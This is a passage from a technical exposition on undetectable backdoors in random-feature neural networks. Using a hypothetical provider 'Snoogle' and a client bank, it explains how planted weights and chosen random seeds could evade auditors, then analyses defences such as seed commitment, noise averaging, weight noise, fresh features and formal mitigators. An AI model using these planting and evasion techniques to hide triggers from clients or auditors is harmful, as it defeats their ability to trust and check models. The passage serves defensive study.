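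The immunity applies only to the final yes-or-no answer. Even without copies, almost every sufficiently small change in the weights leaves this answer the same, which is why people normally train a classifier on its score. A client who extracted one copy of a cosine network and trained on that copy's score would get useful gradients again.

An auditor who has the weights can also see the copies. If a network has three million hidden units but only one million distinct rows, the auditor can find the repeats by sorting the rows. Independent Gaussian draws would practically never produce a repeated row. Snoogle could shuffle the units, or reverse the signs of a row and its phase, which leaves a cosine unit's output unchanged. The auditor would then have to ignore order and sign when comparing rows, which is hardly more work. The auditor can see the voting unit too, since a random-feature network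 has no such layer.

The tripled network is thus detectable if the client ordered random Fourier features. If the client had ordered three copies of the network with a majority vote, the planted version would be undetectable and immune to gradient steps. A client is unlikely to order that, but the example shows how much an undetectability claim depends on the choice of honest algorithm. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) assume that honest providers also obfuscate their networks before delivery. They consider white-box undetectability unlikely for arbitrary training procedures.

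### What the 2026 extensions count as honest

Each of the three extensions from 2026 compares its backdoored networks with a different honest baseline. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* is closest to the original theorem. Its honest network has the narrow, untrained Gaussian first layer described earlier. The provider can train the later layers, as long as they don't magnify or shrink differences by more than a limited factor, and the inputs must be whole numbers. The backdoored network differs only in the first layer's random numbers. The guarantee is statistical, so it holds even against auditors with unlimited time.

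The other two extensions start from trained image classifiers, so they have no Gaussian draw to replace. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* creates one by adding Gaussian noise to the trained weights, and it treats the noisy reference copies as honest. Its guarantee is computational and rests on the hardness of sparse PCA. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* objects that training would not naturally produce such a network. The noise also changes some predictions, as the noisy copies agreed with the originals on 97.17 to 99.97 per cent of images, depending on the network and data. *Backdoor Channels* instead uses ordinarily trained weights as its baseline, which is what a customer would expect to receive. But the distribution of those weights is unknown, so the paper can only conjecture that detection is impractical, and only for customers who can't train clean networks for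 comparison. It also doesn't give a definite range for the strength of the planted signal.

### A correct run with chosen random numbers

A bank that can't tell whether its network has a backdoor might ask Snoogle to prove that it trained the network as instructed. Cryptographers have developed proofs that a provider ran a given program on given inputs. A client can check such a proof with much less work than running the program would take.

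For a random-feature network, the inputs to the program include the random numbers. If Snoogle supplies them, it can feed in planted rows, run the client's program faithfully, and give a valid proof, because the program does produce the network Snoogle delivers from those numbers. Any list of real numbers could in principle come from a Gaussian draw, so the planted rows are valid inputs.

Goldwasser and colleagues point out that only the random number generator needs tampering with, so the attacker doesn't have to be the company that trains the network. Whoever wrote the function that supplies Gaussian numbers could plant the same key in every cosine network that honest companies train with it.

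Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the backdoor remains undetectable even if Snoogle also discloses its random numbers to the bank. Computers usually start with uniform random numbers and convert them to Gaussian ones. One method turns a number u between 0 and 1 into the value that a Gaussian number stays below with probability u. For example, u = 0.6915 gives a weight of 0.5, and u = 0.1151 gives −1.2. Snoogle can reverse this conversion to compute a suitable u for every planted weight, then disclose the list. The list contains the same information as the weights, so a test that detected the backdoor from the list could also detect it from the weights.

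### Deriving the weights from a public seed

A seed is a short random number, typically 256 bits long, that a fixed program expands into as many numbers as a computation needs. Publishing the seed restricts Snoogle far more than publishing the full list of random numbers. That list is as long as the list of weights, so every choice of weights has a matching list. With D = 10,000 and a million hidden units, the first layer has ten billion weights, but there are only about 10⁷⁷ different 256-bit seeds, so almost no set of weights has a matching seed.

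The chance that even one seed produces a planted network is negligible. For a given key, an honest row has a 1 in 500 chance of lying within 0.001 of a half-integer layer. The probability that all million rows do so is about 10^(−2,700,000). Allowing for every seed and, at k = 10, every key to the necessary precision raises this probability by a factor of less than 10²⁰⁰.

Snoogle could still try many seeds and keep the one that best suits its key. After 10¹⁸ attempts, it could expect to raise the flip rate from 50 per cent to about 50.2 per cent in a network with a million hidden units, or to about 56 per cent in one with 1,000. The larger increase in the small network is a good reason not to let Snoogle choose the seed for a network of that size.

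The bank must expand the seed itself and check that the result closely matches the delivered first layer. If the tolerance were loose, Snoogle could start from the correct weights and slide each row to the nearest half-integer layer, as van Harskamp's program did. This moves a row by at most 1/(4√k). If the key's entries have equal size, each active weight changes by at most 1/(4k), which is 0.025 at k = 10 and 0.00025 at k = 1,000. The tolerance must be far smaller than these values, which is practical because rounding errors in 32-bit numbers are usually around 10⁻⁷.

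The bank also needs to trust the program that expands the seed. If Snoogle wrote it, the program could contain the key and turn every seed into planted rows, and the bank's comparison would still match. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a precedent from ordinary cryptography, in which researchers discovered a backdoor in Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator approved by the US standards agency NIST. A published, widely studied generator that neither party designed is safer.

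### Who should supply the randomness

Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to keep a provider from choosing the random numbers. The client can supply them, the provider can prove that it sampled them properly, or several parties can generate them together.

For a random-feature network, it is easiest for the client to supply the random numbers. Drawing ten billion Gaussian numbers takes little computing power compared with fitting the output layer. Stored as 32-bit numbers, they would take up 40 gigabytes, but the bank only has to send Snoogle a 256-bit seed. When the network comes back, the bank can check the first layer and phases directly, without a cryptographic proof. It would need a proof only to confirm that Snoogle had fitted the output weights as instructed, and it could avoid that by fitting them itself.

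If Snoogle then trains the first layer, the bank can no longer check the finished weights by comparing them with the expanded seed. It would have to repeat the training or demand a proof that Snoogle started from the right weights and followed the instructions. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training.

A proof of proper sampling must also cover where the numbers came from. Snoogle could prove that it used an agreed program to derive them from a seed outside its control. Proving only that the numbers pass statistical tests would not rule out a backdoor, because planted weights pass every efficient test. A proof of the derivation would be useful if Snoogle wanted to keep the weights secret and only let the bank query the network, since cryptographic proofs can hide the data they are about.

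If the bank and Snoogle don't trust each other to choose the seed, they can toss coins jointly, using a kind of protocol that Manuel Blum introduced in 1981:

1. Snoogle picks a random string of bits and sends the bank a commitment to it. This works like a sealed envelope, because the bank can't read the string and Snoogle can't change it.
2. The bank picks its own random string and sends it openly.
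3. Snoogle reveals its string, and the bank checks it against the commitment.
4. They combine the strings bit by bit, writing 0 where the two bits agree and 1 where they differ. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101.

The seed is random as long as at least one side chose its string at random. Without the commitment, Snoogle could wait for the bank's string and then pick its own to produce any seed it liked. Snoogle can still refuse to reveal its string if it dislikes the result, so the bank shouldn't allow unlimited new attempts. If several independent servers replaced the two parties, a regulator or other customers could also rely on the seed, as long as at least one server was honest.

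All these remedies assume that the client knows which algorithm it wants and needs Snoogle only for computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues think it is much harder to protect a client that also relies on the provider's expertise, and they leave that case for future work. A bank that asks Snoogle to design the network has no specification of its own to check the weights against. Snoogle could recommend an unusual weight distribution, present it as good engineering, and truthfully prove that it had sampled the weights from that distribution.

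## Removing the backdoor without finding it

The undetectability theorem rules out an efficient test for planted weights, but it doesn't rule out treating every network the bank buys, whether or not it has a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands without first checking for germs, and credits the comparison to Or Zamir, a co-author of the original theorem. A useful treatment must stop the key from working and leave an honest network about as accurate as before.

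### Averaging over noisy inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues proposed one treatment in the same paper as the backdoors. The bank replaces the network h, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, with

H(x) = average of h(x + t),

where t is random noise with an independent Gaussian value of standard deviation σ in each coordinate. Write f*(x) for the correct answer. Suppose that f* changes by at most L per unit of distance, and that the inputs are spread uniformly over some region U. The paper then proves a robustness bound and an accuracy bound:

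- |H(x) − H(y)| ≤ e√2 · ‖x − y‖/σ
- error of H ≤ error of h + 2Lσ√D

The error here is the average distance from the correct answer over U. The robustness bound needs no assumptions about the data or about who built the network, because H(x) and H(y) average the same function over two clouds of points that mostly overlap when σ is large. The bank can therefore apply the treatment before measuring the accuracy. It estimates H by running the network on noisy copies of the input. By the paper's formula, about 1,060 copies give H to within 0.1 with 99 per cent confidence, and 106,000 give it to within 0.01.

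Goldwasser and colleagues don't apply this theorem to their own cosine backdoor. The calculations below do, and they show that averaging doesn't remove it.

Suppose the key reverses the network at every noisy point, so that h(x + s + t) = −h(x + t) for every t. Averaging both sides gives

H(x + s) = −H(x).

The averaged network has the same backdoor as the original for any value of σ. In practice, the flip fails at a small share q of points, so H(x + s) differs from −H(x) by at most 2q. For layers with noise β = 0.001, q is about 0.2 per cent.

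The robustness bound still holds, but it does so because the averaged network's outputs shrink toward zero. If H(x + s) = −H(x) and the two differ by at most ¼, both must lie within ⅛ of zero. At k = 10 the key has length 6.3, and the published bound guarantees a difference of at most ¼ once σ reaches about 97. Beyond that point, the averaged network's output is within ⅛ of zero for every input, activated or not.

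The published constant, e√2 ≈ 3.8, is larger than necessary. Computing the overlap of the two Gaussian clouds exactly replaces it with √(2/π) ≈ 0.8, so σ = 20 is enough instead of 97. Both values of σ are far larger than the kernel's length scale of 0.16. At σ = 97, the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of about 610 length scales. With D = 10,000, the noise moves an input a total distance of about σ√D = 9,700, or 61,000 length scales.

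The network's usable signal disappears long before that. By the averaging formula from the discussion of robustness certificates, each cosine feature shrinks by a factor of about exp(−2π²σ²D). For D = 10,000 and k = 10, this gives:

| σ | Distance moved, σ√D | Share of the score that survives | Guaranteed limit on the key's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.82 | None |
| 0.003 | 0.3 | 0.17 | None |
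| 0.01 | 1 | 0.000000003 | None |
| 20 | 2,000 | 10^(−34,000,000) | 0.25 |

A popular variant takes a majority vote among the noisy copies instead of an average. In *Backdoors in ML*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Alam and Saalmann (2026) state that if a share p of the copies votes for the winning class, the outcome stays the same for every input within a distance σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In a planted network, x and x + s have the same p but opposite winners, so the balls of this radius around them can't overlap. The radius is therefore at most half the key's length, or about 3.2 at k = 10. With σ = 20, this limits the winning class to 56% of the vote.

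### Why the accuracy guarantee doesn't help

This result is compatible with the accuracy bound because of where the activated inputs lie. The two seem to conflict because the bound guarantees that an accurate network stays accurate after averaging.

Let e(x) be the network's error at x. Where the key reverses the output, h(x) and h(x + s) add up to zero, so

e(x) + e(x + s) ≥ |f*(x) + f*(x + s)| ≥ 2|f*(x)| − L‖s‖.

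If the correct answers are close to 1 or −1 and change by at most ¼ over the length of the key, the two errors add up to at least 1.75. If the network's average error over U is also 0.1, at most about 11 per cent of inputs can still be in U after activation. Most activated inputs of an accurate planted network must therefore lie outside the data distribution, where the accuracy bound does not apply.

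The proof sets h, f* and H to zero outside U. Similarly, a bank that knew where U ended could refuse every input outside it, which would block most activated inputs without any averaging.

Setting f* to zero outside U also requires the correct answers to fade to zero towards the edge of U, a condition the theorem doesn't state. If f* were 1 throughout U, L would be zero there and the bound would allow no added error. But H would be wrong near the edge, because the average would include zeros from outside U.

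This condition settles the case of σ = 97. For the added error to stay below 0.1 at D = 10,000, L can be at most about 5 × 10⁻⁶. The correct answer can then reach 1 only at points at least 190,000 from the edge of U. Adding a key of length 6.3 can't move such an input out of U. By the inequality above, the planted network must then have an average error of about 1 on these inputs, so Snoogle couldn't deliver an accurate one.

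Averaging can still protect a network against perturbations much shorter than σ. Goldwasser and colleagues give an example with L = D^(−3/4) and σ = εD^(1/4), where ε is the network's original error and the averaged network's error is at most 3ε. But at D = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the protected distance is only 0.065. With the same ε, protecting inputs against a key of length 6.3 would require about 9 × 10¹¹ input coordinates.

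They also warn that an attacker who knows σ can prepare for it. For instance, a modified version of the digital-signature backdoor can use error-correcting codes to keep working after the bank adds noise. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* objects more generally that averaging relies on the network being correct near the input, and a malicious trainer can corrupt that whole neighbourhood. The cosine key already does this, since it reverses the network's output all around every activated input.

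### Noise in the weights

The bank can do better by adding noise to the first-layer weights instead of the inputs. It adds an independent Gaussian number with standard deviation η to every weight, then refits the output layer on data it trusts. This disturbs the half-integers in the same way as training the first layer, so by the formula in the previous section the strength of the flip falls to

exp(−8π²kη²).

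At k = 10 and η = 0.05, the key's strength is about 14 per cent. The key then changes about 54 per cent of predictions, little more than a random vector would. With the same noise and k = 100, the strength is about 3 × 10⁻⁹.

Adding noise to a first layer that has no backdoor does no harm, because Gaussian weights plus Gaussian noise are still Gaussian. The noise raises their variance from 1 to 1 + η², an increase of 0.25 per cent at η = 0.05, and the bank can undo that by rescaling.

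Slightly more noise erases the planted structure altogether. After rescaling, the density of a planted row along the key is the ordinary bell curve multiplied by approximately

1 − 2ρ · cos(2πγt), with ρ = exp(−2π²γ²η²/(1 + η²)).

For a network with a million hidden units and k = 10, η = 0.12 makes ρ about 0.000014. Summed over all the rows, the remaining ripple gives any test an advantage of at most about one percentage point, even if the tester has unlimited time and knows the key. The treated layer is therefore statistically almost the same as an honest one.

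The bank doesn't need to know k, because a key has to be long to stay hidden, and longer keys are more sensitive to noise in the weights. Setting η to about 0.4 gives the same protection against a key as short as 2, which is less than a third of the length at k = 10. But the calculation assumes that Snoogle used the published construction. A provider could also have chosen the phases dishonestly, so a bank that refits the output layer should redraw the phases too.

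Weight noise is much less effective on the ReLU network, where the signal is extra variance rather than a precise position. The noise raises the variance in every direction, which reduces the spike from θ to θ/(1 + η²). Cutting θ from 0.05 to 0.005 requires η = 3, and noise then accounts for nine tenths of the variance in the treated weights.

### Fresh features

The simplest remedy is to discard Snoogle's first layer, draw a new one, and refit the output layer. This completely removes both white-box backdoors, along with anything else Snoogle may have hidden in the weights. It also takes no more computation than adding noise and refitting. Either way, the bank draws one Gaussian number per weight, computes the new features for its training examples, and fits the output layer once. For the ReLU network, fitting the output layer only requires choosing a single threshold.

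Keeping the old first layer has no benefit, because that layer contains nothing learned from data. If the first layer had been trained, discarding it would lose much of what the client had paid for.

For a cosine network with D = 10,000, a million hidden units and 100,000 training examples, computing the features takes about 10¹⁵ multiplications, and a least-squares fit takes roughly 10¹⁶ more. A processor that performs 10¹³ multiplications a second would finish in about 20 minutes, if it had enough memory. A bank with such a machine and its own labelled data could have trained the network without Snoogle. Without the machine, it would have to outsource the fitting again, this time with a first layer it had drawn itself or derived from a trusted seed.

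Adding noise to the weights saves work only if the bank can keep the old output weights, which depends on the length of its inputs. The noise shifts a feature's angle at x by a random amount with standard deviation η‖x‖. If inputs have length 1, the features at η = 0.05 keep a correlation of 0.95 with their old values. At an activated input, whose length is about 6.4 when k = 10, only 13 per cent of the reversed signal survives. The bank could thus remove most of the key's effect without any training data, but this would cause some errors on inputs with small margins. If inputs have length 100, which is typical when each of 10,000 coordinates varies by about 1, the correlation falls to about 10⁻²¹⁴ and the old output weights become useless.

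A bank with plenty of unlabelled applications but few labelled ones can instead run the suspect network on ordinary applications, treat its answers as labels, and fit a new output layer on fresh features. The new first layer is independent of the key, so adding s no longer has a systematic effect. The new network may still inherit Snoogle's mistakes on ordinary inputs, whether deliberate or not. Christiano and colleagues rely on the same principle in their defence.

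### A definition of safe removal

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues developed a formal theory of removing backdoors without detecting them. They start with a method from the 1980s for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u and y − u, then add the results. All three steps are correct at least 61 per cent of the time, so the most common answer over many choices of u is almost certainly right, even though the user never learns which inputs cause errors.

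A *mitigator* can query the suspect model f and draw labelled examples from the true data distribution. It must produce accurate predictions whose distribution is essentially the same whichever accurate f the attacker supplied, so the attacker has almost no influence over the outcome. A *global* mitigator returns a new model, while a *local* one returns a prediction for a single input.

A mitigator must also use far fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the client could ignore f and train one. Drawing fresh features and refitting would meet the security requirement perfectly but not this one, because it amounts to training a new model.

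The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the client can check with a modest number of labelled examples. The client must also assume without checking that the correct labels have a suitable structure, because no mitigator can beat retraining for every kind of data. If the labels follow no pattern, for example, the client learns no more from a query to the model than from one extra labelled example.

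### Three kinds of structure

#### Functions with a few strong patterns

The global mitigator applies when inputs are lists of D values, each 1 or −1, and every list is equally likely. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of *parities*, which are products of selected coordinates. The theorem requires the labels to be close to a function in which every parity has a weight that is either zero or at least τ in absolute value. Shallow decision trees are examples of such functions.

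Suppose this function and the suspect model each have an average squared error of at most τ²/36. Their weights can then differ by at most τ/3. A parity in the true function has a weight of at least 2τ/3 in the suspect model, and any other parity has at most τ/3. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm can find the large weights by querying the model. It returns the same list of parities whatever the attacker did, except with negligible probability. The mitigator then discards the model's weights and estimates new ones from clean examples.

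This takes polynomial time for functions that combine at most log D coordinates at a time, whereas researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all such functions from random examples alone. But the theorem applies only if the suspect model is extremely accurate. For yes-or-no labels with D = 128, the model must make fewer than two errors per million inputs.

#### Linear functions

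The other mitigators are local and predict real numbers. They assume that inputs are uniform over a bounded convex region. If the correct answers are nearly linear, the mitigator handles an input x* as follows:

1. Draw a random point x from the region.
2. Draw a second point x' on the line through x* and x, in such a way that x' by itself is also uniform over the region.
3. Query the model at x and x', and extend the straight line through the two answers back to x*.
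4. Repeat many times and take the median.

Each query on its own looks like an ordinary random input, so the model usually answers it well, even if the attacker chose x*. This would not hold if x' were chosen uniformly along the line. Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface, so the probability density at distance r from x* must grow as r^(D−1).

As a result, x and x' tend to be close together and far from x*, so extending the line magnifies errors. The theorem allows for magnification by a factor of 20D. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 when D = 10,000, the suspect model must be within 5 × 10⁻⁷ of the correct answer on at least 99 per cent of inputs. The number of queries doesn't depend on D, and the method needs no labelled examples, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to D.

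An improved version reduces the magnification to about D^(9/10) and prevents the attacker from shifting the average prediction. It needs some labelled examples and assumes the noise in the true labels isn't malicious.

#### Polynomials

For polynomials of degree d, the mitigator queries d + 1 points on a line and fits a curve through the returned values. The magnification is now 4(80Dd²)^d, where D is the number of inputs. For degree 2 and 100 inputs, this is about four billion. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that some growth of the form D raised to a multiple of d is unavoidable for a closely related task.

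### Do the theorems cover random-feature networks?

These mitigators only query the model, so they can be run on a cosine network with a planted backdoor just as on any other network. Whether their guarantees hold depends on the task, and the theorems don't cover most of the tasks for which people choose random Fourier features.

The linear and polynomial theorems cover real-valued answers, but the bank needs two classes. A client whose data followed a linear rule would also have little reason to use random features. Points drawn at random from a region in 10,000 dimensions usually lie many kernel length scales from x*, so the model's answers there give almost no information about the correct answer at x*. This method of correction cannot work without some global rule that connects distant points.

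The parity theorem covers classification, but only for inputs made up of 1s and −1s. The cosine key has real-valued entries, so an activated input no longer consists only of 1s and −1s, and the bank could reject it by checking the format.

### Choosing between detection and removal

In Christiano and colleagues' game, the attacker chooses the data distribution but not the trigger, whereas in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, the data comes from nature and the attacker chooses the input. The second setup suits Snoogle's customers better, since they decide what to submit. A mitigator also only has to give an answer that the attacker couldn't have steered, without deciding whether the original answer was changed.

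Alam and Saalmann compare averaging, mitigation based on global structure, and cryptographic proof of honest training. Averaging applies to more kinds of data than mitigation based on global structure, which gives stronger guarantees where that structure exists. Proof of honest training doesn't protect against false training data. They leave open what structure is needed to remove a backdoor, how well removal works in practice, and whether local averaging and global structure can be combined.

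In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) give a theoretical reason to do part of the defense after an input arrives. Under cryptographic assumptions, they construct a task with many valid answers per question, on which a defender who does more computation after seeing the questions withstands attacks that defeat every fixed model with the same training budget. The task is artificial. Because their defender trained the model honestly, the result concerns ordinary adversarial examples, which a cosine network with fresh features still has after the backdoor is gone.
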